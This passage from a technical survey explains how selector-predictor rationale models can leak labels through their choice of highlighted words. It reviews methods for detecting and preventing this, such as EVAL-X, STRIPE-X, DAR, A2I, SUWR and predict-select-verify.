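*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that accuracy reveals little about this problem. Its experiment on reviews of beers' palate started training from selectors skewed toward degenerate choices. With the mildest skew, a standard selector-predictor model was 87.2% accurate, and its rationales had an F1 of 43.9 against human highlights. With the strongest skew, the model was 87.6% accurate, but F1 was only 8.8. Because the experiment deliberately caused this failure, the figures don't show how often it happens in normal training.

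Yu and colleagues expect degeneration to be less common when the model predicts a rating, as in the original beer experiments, because a rating gives the selector more detailed feedback than a choice between two labels. When they trained the Lei model to predict ratings, 90.1% of the words it selected matched human highlights, compared with 86.14% when they trained it to predict one of two labels. The good results of the 2016 beer experiments may therefore make the design look safer for classification than it is.

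### False correlations in clean data

A code needs some initial connection between a pattern and a label. The training data can supply one, which is why Lei and colleagues chose reviews with less correlated ratings. Liu and colleagues argue that the selector can create a false correlation itself, even when the data is clean.

Suppose that half of the reviews are positive and every review contains a period, so the presence of a period doesn't help predict the label. Early in training, the selector might happen to pick a period from 60% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones. Then 60% of the rationales with a period come from positive reviews, so the predictor begins to treat a period as a sign of "positive". Picking a period now lowers the loss on positive reviews and raises it on negative ones. The selector therefore picks more periods from positive reviews and fewer from negative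 ones, which makes the predictor rely on them even more.

In their notation, Y is the label, Z is a candidate rationale, and g is the selector. Even if Y and Z are independent in the dataset, they need not be independent given g:

P(Y | Z) = P(Y), but P(Y | Z, g) ≠ P(Y)

The predictor learns only from the selected words, so it learns P(Y | Z, g), which earlier researchers had treated as P(Y | Z). In an example that Liu and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, a standard model correctly classified a beer review as positive about appearance, using only a period as its rationale.

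To test how easily a predictor learns from irrelevant text, researchers trained a selector only to pick about 10% of each review, with no reward for accurate predictions. A predictor trained on these fragments of beer reviews was about 95% accurate on the training data, close to the accuracy of a predictor trained on full reviews. The predictor trained on full reviews classified only about 58% of the same fragments correctly. The researchers conclude that the fragments contained little real evidence and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

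This experiment supports only part of their argument. The predictor trained on fragments did not do well on new reviews, so it had probably memorized accidental features of about 30,000 training texts. A selector that ignores the label can't create a correlation that holds beyond the training data. The 58% may also underestimate the evidence in the fragments, because it comes from a model trained on full reviews. The experiment does show that a predictor can score well in training when given almost any words. A selector that learns from the predictor's training errors may therefore get little correction when it picks bad ones.

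In FRESH, the selector receives no feedback from the predictor, so training can't reinforce a code between them in this way. The predictor can still learn from any pattern in the selector's choices.

### A plausible word in place of the real reason

A selector can leak the label without relying on punctuation or odd positions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a "dominant selector", which chooses a label for one reason and then picks a different word that will lead the predictor to the same label.

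One of their imagined examples is the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it wrongly classifies this one as negative and then picks "disappointed" as the rationale. If the review had been about Hawaii, the model would have labeled it positive. Training a selector to imitate human highlights encourages this behavior, because people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason.

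The word "disappointed" alone is weak evidence that a review is negative, since phrases like "not disappointed" are common, but it becomes strong evidence for the predictor if the selector picks it only after deciding that a review is negative. Suppose 100 training reviews contain the word, 60 of them are negative, and 95% of the selector's decisions are right. The selector then picks the word from 57 negative reviews and 2 positive ones, so the predictor learns that a selected "disappointed" means a negative review about 97% of the time.

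The model would seem to the user to have made an innocent mistake in misunderstanding "disappointed". Its actual fault, how it treats films about Iran, would remain hidden. Jacovi and Goldberg write that a system meant to select and then predict may instead predict, select and predict again.

The problem also makes it harder to challenge a decision. In another imagined example, a long review praises a book holder as sturdy and complains about its price and its clamps. One model highlights only "nice" and labels the review positive. The rationale can't confirm or refute a claim that sturdiness played no part in this decision, because the selector may have weighed sturdiness before picking "nice". A rationale that included the main praise and complaints would make it easier to believe that the predictor had weighed them, but it wouldn't prove it.

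### Whether people can understand the selector

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale is only as understandable as the selector that produced it. They compare a rationale to the list of numbers that an image classifier computes just before choosing a label. Those numbers have some meaning, since similar images get similar numbers, but few people would call them an explanation, because nobody knows how the network arrived at them. The words in a rationale are easier to read, but they also come from a network that nobody understands.

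Zheng and colleagues tested a selector on film-review sentences from SST, using a program to replace one noun, verb or adjective with a close synonym, such as "slice" for "piece". They compared the rationales before and after the change, counting only cases in which the model's label stayed the same. People checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 kept the same sentiment. For all 91, they considered the original rationale still adequate.

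Even so, 33.5% of the replacements changed the HardKuma model's rationale, and 22.6% changed the Lei model's. In the Lei model, 78.3% of the changes affected the replaced word itself, compared with only 29.6% in HardKuma, where the rest affected other words, often five or more words away. HardKuma's selector was less stable even though its predictions were more accurate (47.3% against 43.3% with five labels).

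Some of this instability may be less serious than it looks. The program produced some ungrammatical sentences, for instance by replacing "has" with "have", and the selectors may have reacted to the errors. Zheng and colleagues also counted any HardKuma mask value above 0 as selected, so a tiny change in the mask could count as a changed rationale.

They also tested whether people could learn to predict the selector's choices. Graduate students with a background in machine learning studied ten examples of real selections before and after a replacement. The students then saw 20 new sentence pairs, each with two possible sets of highlights, and had to identify the real set. They were right in 45 of 80 cases, while guessing would give about 40. Some relied on grammar or unusual words, and others said they often guessed.

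Neither study tests for leakage directly, because a selector can be unstable without passing on the label. But both show that people are unlikely to discover a code by reading rationales. If readers can't tell a real selection from a false one, they also can't tell whether the selector picked a word for its meaning or as a signal.

### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give one definition that covers all the examples so far, including meaningless punctuation, positions and plausible words. They point out that a rationale contains both the selected words and the fact that the selector chose exactly those words. A rationale encodes the label if the choice reveals something about the label that the words themselves do not.

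Let e(x) be the mask that the selector produces for text x, v a particular mask, and xᵥ the words at the positions that v selects. Let Eᵥ be 1 if e(x) = v and 0 if not. For particular words a, the rationale is encoding if y and Eᵥ are not independent given xᵥ = a, which means that

P(y | xᵥ = a, Eᵥ = 1) ≠ P(y | xᵥ = a)

This covers only rationales that the selector produces with a probability above zero. The label y can be either the correct label or a model's prediction, depending on which one the rationale is meant to explain.

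The right-hand side is the probability of a label among all texts with these words in these positions. The left-hand side includes only those texts for which the selector picked exactly these words. With made-up figures, the comparison might look like this:

| Selected words | Negative, among all reviews with these words in these positions | Negative, when the selector picks exactly these words |
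|---|---|---|
| "The cast", picked by the system with a hidden classifier | 50% | 97% |
| "disappointed", picked by a dominant selector | 60% | 97% |
| "plot is dull", picked whenever it occurs | 90% | 90% |

The first two selectors encode the label, but the third does not, because knowing which words it chose gives no information about the label beyond the words themselves. Puli and colleagues describe rationales without encoding as "what you see is what you get", even though words outside the rationale may have influenced the selection.

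This standard is hard to meet. Suppose the third selector picked "plot is dull" only when a review contained no compliments. The share of negative reviews might then rise from 90% to 96%, and the rationale would be encoding, even though "plot is dull" is a genuine reason. Most selectors that compare different parts of a text before choosing will probably encode to some extent, so the size of the difference is more informative than whether there is one.

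The definition also covers a more ordinary kind of omission, where the selector leaves out a feature that matters only because it determines which other features are relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes images of the heart relevant. When the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. If the selector picks the heart images only when troponin is abnormal, the choice of image reveals the troponin result, so the selector can leave troponin out and include one fewer feature.

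Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution under their training objective leaves out such deciding features, provided that each case leads to a different set of relevant features. In tests with artificial data, three methods that trained a selector and a predictor together included the deciding feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, although it mattered in every case. The best solution would never include it, and Jethani and colleagues attribute its inclusion in one of the methods to incomplete training. L2X includes it because the method sets a fixed limit on the number of features, so leaving one out brings no benefit if there is room for it.

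Puli and colleagues found the same omission in rationales from Llama 3, which has no separate predictor to receive a signal. They wrote artificial reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." and others whose last sentence told the reader to swap the two adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it had based its answer on. It selected only "hollow" for the review above, and only "resplendent" when the last sentence swapped the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the last sentence, which was needed to tell which adjective that was.

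## Ways to detect and prevent label leakage

A selector leaks the label when which words it selects reveals more about the label than the words themselves do. Reading the rationale or checking the system's accuracy rarely exposes this. Researchers have tried detecting leakage with independent models, training systems to discourage it, and choosing the label before the rationale.

### Scoring a selection with an independent model

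One way to judge a selection is to train a new model on the selected words and measure its accuracy. FRESH trains its predictor this way, and Jethani and colleagues describe an earlier test, ROAR, as the same procedure with masked inputs. Retraining exposes the model to fragments, which a model trained on full texts hasn't seen. But the new model learns from the selector's output, so it can also learn a code in which the choice of words signals the label. If a selector picks "The cast" from negative reviews and a single word from positive ones, a retrained model will soon label both correctly.

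Jethani and colleagues' alternative, EVAL-X, trains the evaluator on random selections. For every training example, it keeps or masks each feature with equal probability, and the evaluator learns to predict the label from the rest. Training maximizes

E_{x,y} E_{r∼B(0.5)} [log q(y | m(x, r))]

where r is the random mask, m(x, r) is the masked input and q is the evaluator's probability for the correct label. The mask doesn't depend on the text or the label, so its pattern contains no code to learn. A perfectly trained evaluator would give the true probability of each label for any set of words. For "The cast", that might be 50%.

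Jethani and colleagues used EVAL-X, an independent model, to expose the one-pixel code for handwritten digits. They also used it to test whether L2X's selections from chest X-rays were enough to recognize an enlarged heart. L2X's own predictor was 75.0% accurate on these selections, but EVAL-X was only 54.0% accurate. About half of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so 54.0% is close to guessing.

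Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, proposes a similar comparison for text. Holvoet defines the "degree of unfaithfulness" as the accuracy of the system's own predictor minus that of an independent predictor on the same rationales. By this measure, L2X's one-pixel code would score 84.6 points. Holvoet also uses the gap as a loss during training to discourage rationales that only the system's own predictor can classify.

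A large gap doesn't always mean leakage. Holvoet allows the independent predictor to be a model trained on full texts, which may handle fragments badly. EVAL-X reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If each word is kept with a probability of one half, a 145-word beer review is almost always cut to between 50 and 95 words, so the evaluator gets practically no training on 20-word rationales. Varying the share of words kept, as Hase and colleagues did when they trained classifiers on fragments, would probably work better for short rationales.

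A simpler check, which needs no extra model, is to compare where the selected text appears for each label. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that its selector degenerated in most cases, usually by picking the first sentence for one label and any other sentence for the other. The researchers therefore kept only versions of the model whose selections came from similar positions for both labels, differing by no more than 20% in any part of the text. This catches codes based on position but not one based on commas and periods. It could also reject a selector that doesn't leak the label if the evidence for different labels tends to appear in different places.

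### Ranking selections that leak

Puli and colleagues define two standards for scores used to detect leakage. A "weak detector" gives its best possible value only to selections that don't leak. A "strong detector" also ranks every selection that doesn't leak above every one that does. They prove that ROAR and FRESH are not even weak detectors, and that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one.

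Their proof uses three yes-or-no features, which could be parts of the artificial reviews in their Llama 3 test. Let a and b be 1 if the first and second adjectives, respectively, are positive and 0 otherwise, and let c represent a closing sentence that determines which adjective describes the film. The three features are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label matches a in 90% of cases if c = 1, and b in 90% of cases if c = 0. A leaking selector picks only the adjective that describes the film, so its choice reveals c.

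Puli and colleagues analyze versions of ROAR and FRESH that give a selection the best possible score if the words it leaves out don't help predict the label. The leaking selection gets this score because it leaves out the other adjective and the closing sentence, which don't help predict the label without the relevant adjective.

The adjective EVAL-X receives could be the irrelevant one, so EVAL-X assigns a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% to the label that matches it. When the selector chooses the adjective, the label actually matches in 90% of cases. The average log-probability is therefore 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = −0.44. Always picking the closing sentence can't leak anything, but it scores only ln 0.5 = −0.69.

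STRIPE-X, the score that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty for leakage:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · E[I(Eᵥ; y | xᵥ)]

Here Eᵥ records whether the selector picked exactly the words v, and I measures how much this fact reveals about the label beyond the words themselves. The penalty is zero only if the selection doesn't leak. In the example, I is 0.10 for the leaking selection. With α = 20, the value used in their experiments, the scores are:

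| Selection | Leaks? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant adjective and closing sentence | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Relevant adjective alone | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always the first adjective | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always the closing sentence | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the leaking selection always ranks last. They tested this with images in which a color determined which of two animal pictures decided the label. EVAL-X scored a leaking selection that left out the color higher (−0.41) than one that always chose the same picture (−0.61). STRIPE-X reversed the order (−0.87 against −0.61).

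When two labels are equally likely, a model that ignores the input gets a score of −0.69, so a STRIPE-X score below −0.69 indicates leakage. Llama 3's explanations of the artificial reviews scored −2.78.

A method that detects leakage well may still not identify the most useful rationale. In the table, always selecting the closing sentence scores better than selecting the right adjective, although the closing sentence alone gives no information about the label. STRIPE-X is also hard to calculate for ordinary text, because it requires an estimate of how likely the selector is to pick a particular set of words. Puli and colleagues scored only Llama 3's five most common selections, in reviews written from two templates. In real reviews, most selections would occur only once. Puli and colleagues also warn that a large α exaggerates estimation errors, while a small one can leave leaks undetected.

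### Training the predictor on random selections

The idea behind EVAL-X can also be used in training. In REAL-X, another method from Jethani and colleagues, the system's own predictor learns only from random selections. The selector then learns to maximize

E_{x,y} E_{s∼g(x)} [log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ|s|]

where s is the selector's mask and |s| is the number of selected features. The predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so the two can't develop a code together.

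On handwritten digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate with its own predictor and 86.7% with a separately trained EVAL-X evaluator. None of the three methods that trained the two networks together exceeded 56.9% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists also ranked the selections for 50 chest X-rays by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, where 1 is best, and the next method's was 2.29.

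The selector still reads the whole input, and it can learn which selections its particular predictor classifies well. This may explain the remaining gap of 7.1 points on digits. REAL-X can also leave out the feature that determines which other features matter. In Jethani and colleagues' artificial data, where REAL-X could select several features, it always included this feature. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature or image patch, it left that feature out in at least 80% of the simulated cases and in all the images. Short rationales are easier to read, but a strict limit on length can bring label leakage back.

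### An adversary that reads the other words

If the selector only encodes the label in its choice of words, most of the real evidence must still be in the words it leaves out. To discourage such codes during training, Yu and colleagues add a third network in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. This network, the complement predictor, tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector learns to help the main predictor and to make the complement predictor fail.

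If L_p is the main predictor's loss and L_c is the complement predictor's loss, the selector receives an extra penalty of

L_g = max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

where h is the required gap between the two losses. Suppose h = 0.5 and the selector picks "The cast" from the example review as a code for "negative". The main predictor gives that label a probability of 0.97, a loss of 0.03. The complement predictor still has both complaints and gives it 0.90, a loss of 0.11, so the penalty is 0.42. If the selector picks "plot is dull" and "ending drags" instead, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.40. The losses are then 0.11 and 0.92, and there is no penalty.

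The adversary helped most with the selector that received the predicted label, where leakage had been worst. On remarks about beers' appearance, the accuracy of predictions from the unselected words fell from 85.8% to 73.6%, while accuracy from the rationale fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. On full beer reviews, the share of selected words that matched human highlights rose from 68.37% to 85.67%. The Lei model had leaked less and changed little on both measures.

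Yu and colleagues also showed people only the unselected words and asked them to guess the sentiment. The participants were right 63.5% of the time with the Lei model and 58.0% with the new model, compared with 50% by chance. The new model's rationales therefore included more of the evidence that people could recognize.

Zheng and colleagues reply that a selector can leave the complement predictor with little evidence and still use a code, by picking both complaints and adding the first word or two of the review as a signal. The longer rationale would make the code harder to notice.

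Yu and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out label leakage. It states that a selection minimizes the training objective if it is sufficient to predict the label, leaves too little evidence in the rest of the text to do so, and stays within the length limits. Zheng and colleagues' selection could meet all three conditions. The length penalty applies only above a set number of words, so a selector that stays below that number can add the signal without being penalized for length.

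### Checking the selection with a full-text predictor

Another approach requires that the selected words can be classified by a model that has never learned to infer labels from the selector's choices. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, found that a predictor trained only on rationales may be unable to classify full texts. In one experiment on hotel reviews, such a predictor classified rationales about service well but recognized only 1% of the positive reviews when given the full text.

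Their method, DAR, first trains a second predictor on full texts and then freezes it. The selector's loss is

L = L_main(r) + L_full-text(r) + penalties for length and scattered words

where both predictors receive only the rationale r. If the selector picks a period as a code for "positive", the main predictor may learn to recognize it, but the full-text predictor will probably remain unsure. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, compared with 0.11 for words to which the full-text predictor gives 0.90. Earlier methods had also used information from the full text, but trained the extra predictor alongside the others, so the selector's bad choices could affect it too.

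DAR's rationales for beers' appearance, smell and palate had F1 scores of 79.8, 74.4 and 66.6 against human highlights. The best earlier results were 72.9, 70.0 and 58.0. With BERT, DAR scored 72.8 for appearance, compared with 20.5 for the Lei model. The researchers also started some training runs with a selector that signaled the label by whether it picked the first word. DAR still learned to select the human-annotated passages in these runs, but the Lei model did not.

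These large improvements in plausibility don't show that the leak is gone. The full-text predictor prevents a rationale from consisting only of a code, but the main predictor can still use a code that accompanies real evidence. A selector that bases a negative label on "Iran" and then picks "disappointed" would also pass, since a full-text predictor is likely to treat "disappointed" as negative. The full-text predictor also isn't trained on fragments, so its feedback may sometimes be wrong.

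The same research group later developed a method that searches for the code. In this method, A2I, which Liu and colleagues published in 2025, training alternates between two steps:

1. An attacker learns to pick words from each text that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a period as a sign of "positive", the attacker can pick periods from negative reviews.
2. The predictor learns to give every label the same probability when it receives the attacker's words. It also continues to learn from the selector's rationales as usual.

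The attacker could pick real evidence for the other label. If it picked "cast is charming" from the example review, the predictor would learn to treat a genuine compliment as uninformative. Liu and colleagues prove that this effect is limited if compliments are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case, compliments are paired equally often with a target of 1 from the selector and a target of 0.5 from the attacker. The predictor then learns to output the average, 0.75, which still counts as "positive".

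With about 10% of the words selected, A2I raised the Lei model's F1 against human highlights from 48.8 to 57.8 for beer appearance, from 63.7 to 66.6 for smell and from 58.7 to 62.0 for palate. It also improved *FR*, a method in which the selector and predictor share an encoder to discourage codes. However, all the text results come from a single random starting point, and such models can vary a lot between runs.

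Without A2I's second step, the attacker usually changed the label, but adding that step cut the success rate to about 50%, as expected if the predictor favored neither label. The original success rate doesn't prove, as Liu and colleagues claim, that the standard predictor had learned meaningless patterns, because an attacker who picks "cast is charming" from a negative review also succeeds without any such pattern. The improved agreement with human highlights is better evidence that the method helps. A2I can't detect a selector that picks a plausible word for some other reason, because the predictor is right to treat that word as evidence.

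### Selecting without reading the rest

All these methods let the selector read the whole text. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, instead require that the selector's choice reveal nothing about the label or the unselected features beyond what the selected features already reveal. They prove that a selector meets this standard if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the features it includes, so changing an unselected word must not change that probability.

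Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), reveals the input gradually:

1. The selector starts without seeing any features and chooses the first one using the same probabilities for every input.
2. It reads that feature and decides whether to stop or select more, based only on what it has read so far.
3. It repeats the second step until it stops or reaches a set limit. It can't remove a feature it has already selected.

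On thirteen-word reviews, for example, the selector might always start with the seventh word. In the example review this is "plot", so the selector might add the next two words, "is dull", and stop. If the seventh word of another review were "and", the selector would have to keep it in the rationale.

To check other methods for leakage, Oosterhuis and colleagues used an artificial task with ten yes-or-no features. For each number of selected features, they calculated the lowest error a method could achieve without leaking. L2X, REAL-X and two other methods all achieved lower errors than this, so they must have leaked. One made perfect predictions from two features, although the answer depended on all ten. SUWR's error was close to the calculated minimum but not below it. In tests on images of clothing, SUWR was more accurate with six small patches than a method that selected the same ten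 patches from every image.

These experiments didn't include text, and the method would be awkward to apply to it. The selector has to choose the first position before reading any of the text, and the most useful place to start varies from review to review. Reading one word at a time also takes many steps for a long text, although the selector could take several words at once.

A selector that avoids leakage has to start blind because of how leakage is defined, so a better algorithm can't fix this. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that if a selector may pick only one feature and all combinations of feature values are possible, it must choose positions with the same probabilities for every input. It therefore can't search a review for the most important word. Even a selector that highlights every opinion word leaks a little, because a reader can infer from the gaps that the other words express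 no opinion. Useful highlights of short texts will usually leak something by this strict standard.

### Choosing the label first

Jacovi and Goldberg propose to prevent leakage by changing the order of selection and prediction. They argue that people can reasonably understand a highlight either as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything needed to make it, or as evidence, chosen after the decision to support it. A system that selects before it predicts can guarantee neither. Its highlights aren't meant as evidence, because it is supposed to select them before deciding on a label. They may not be a fair summary either, because the selector may have made a hidden decision first.

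They think highlights could work as summaries if the selector had no access to the classification task, but they know of no model like this. They therefore recommend aiming for evidence, with a procedure they call predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor labels the full text.
2. The selector picks words that support this label.
3. The predictor labels the selected words alone, and the system accepts them only if the label stays the same.

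For the example review, the predictor first labels the full text "negative". The selector might then select "plot is dull", which passes if the predictor also labels those three words negative. The selector can't pass the label to the predictor, because the predictor has already produced it. This rules out both meaningless codes and plausible words that hide a decision made by the selector. Classifying the full text also avoids the loss of accuracy that comes from classifying fragments.

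Passing the verification step doesn't show that the predictor relied on the selected words when it read the full text, because many excerpts from one review can lead to the same label. If the predictor tends to answer "negative" when it has little information, even "The cast" could pass. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that many selections can pass and that the selector needs a further rule to find a meaningful one. They suggest highlights that explain why the predictor chose one label rather than a particular alternative. They also say that the selected words need not include all the evidence the predictor used.

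The first of Zheng and colleagues' two objections is that the predictor has to label texts with words masked out, which may be unlike its training data, so its answers could be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this by using BERT, which learned to fill in masked words during pretraining, and by adding randomly highlighted texts when they train it for the task. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that such training makes a classifier much more accurate on fragments and slightly less accurate on full texts. The training doesn't guarantee a sensible answer for every fragment, but it makes this objection the weaker of the two.

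The second objection is that the rationale should come before the decision. Zheng and colleagues want the selector to collect all the relevant evidence without bias and the classifier to weigh it. A selector that already has the label "negative" doesn't need to include "cast is charming", so the reader can't tell whether the predictor weighed the compliment. This makes the decision harder to challenge. But selecting first helps only if the selector collects evidence for both labels. Zheng and colleagues accept that checking this requires understanding how the selector works, and participants in their study could barely tell the selector's real choices from false ones.
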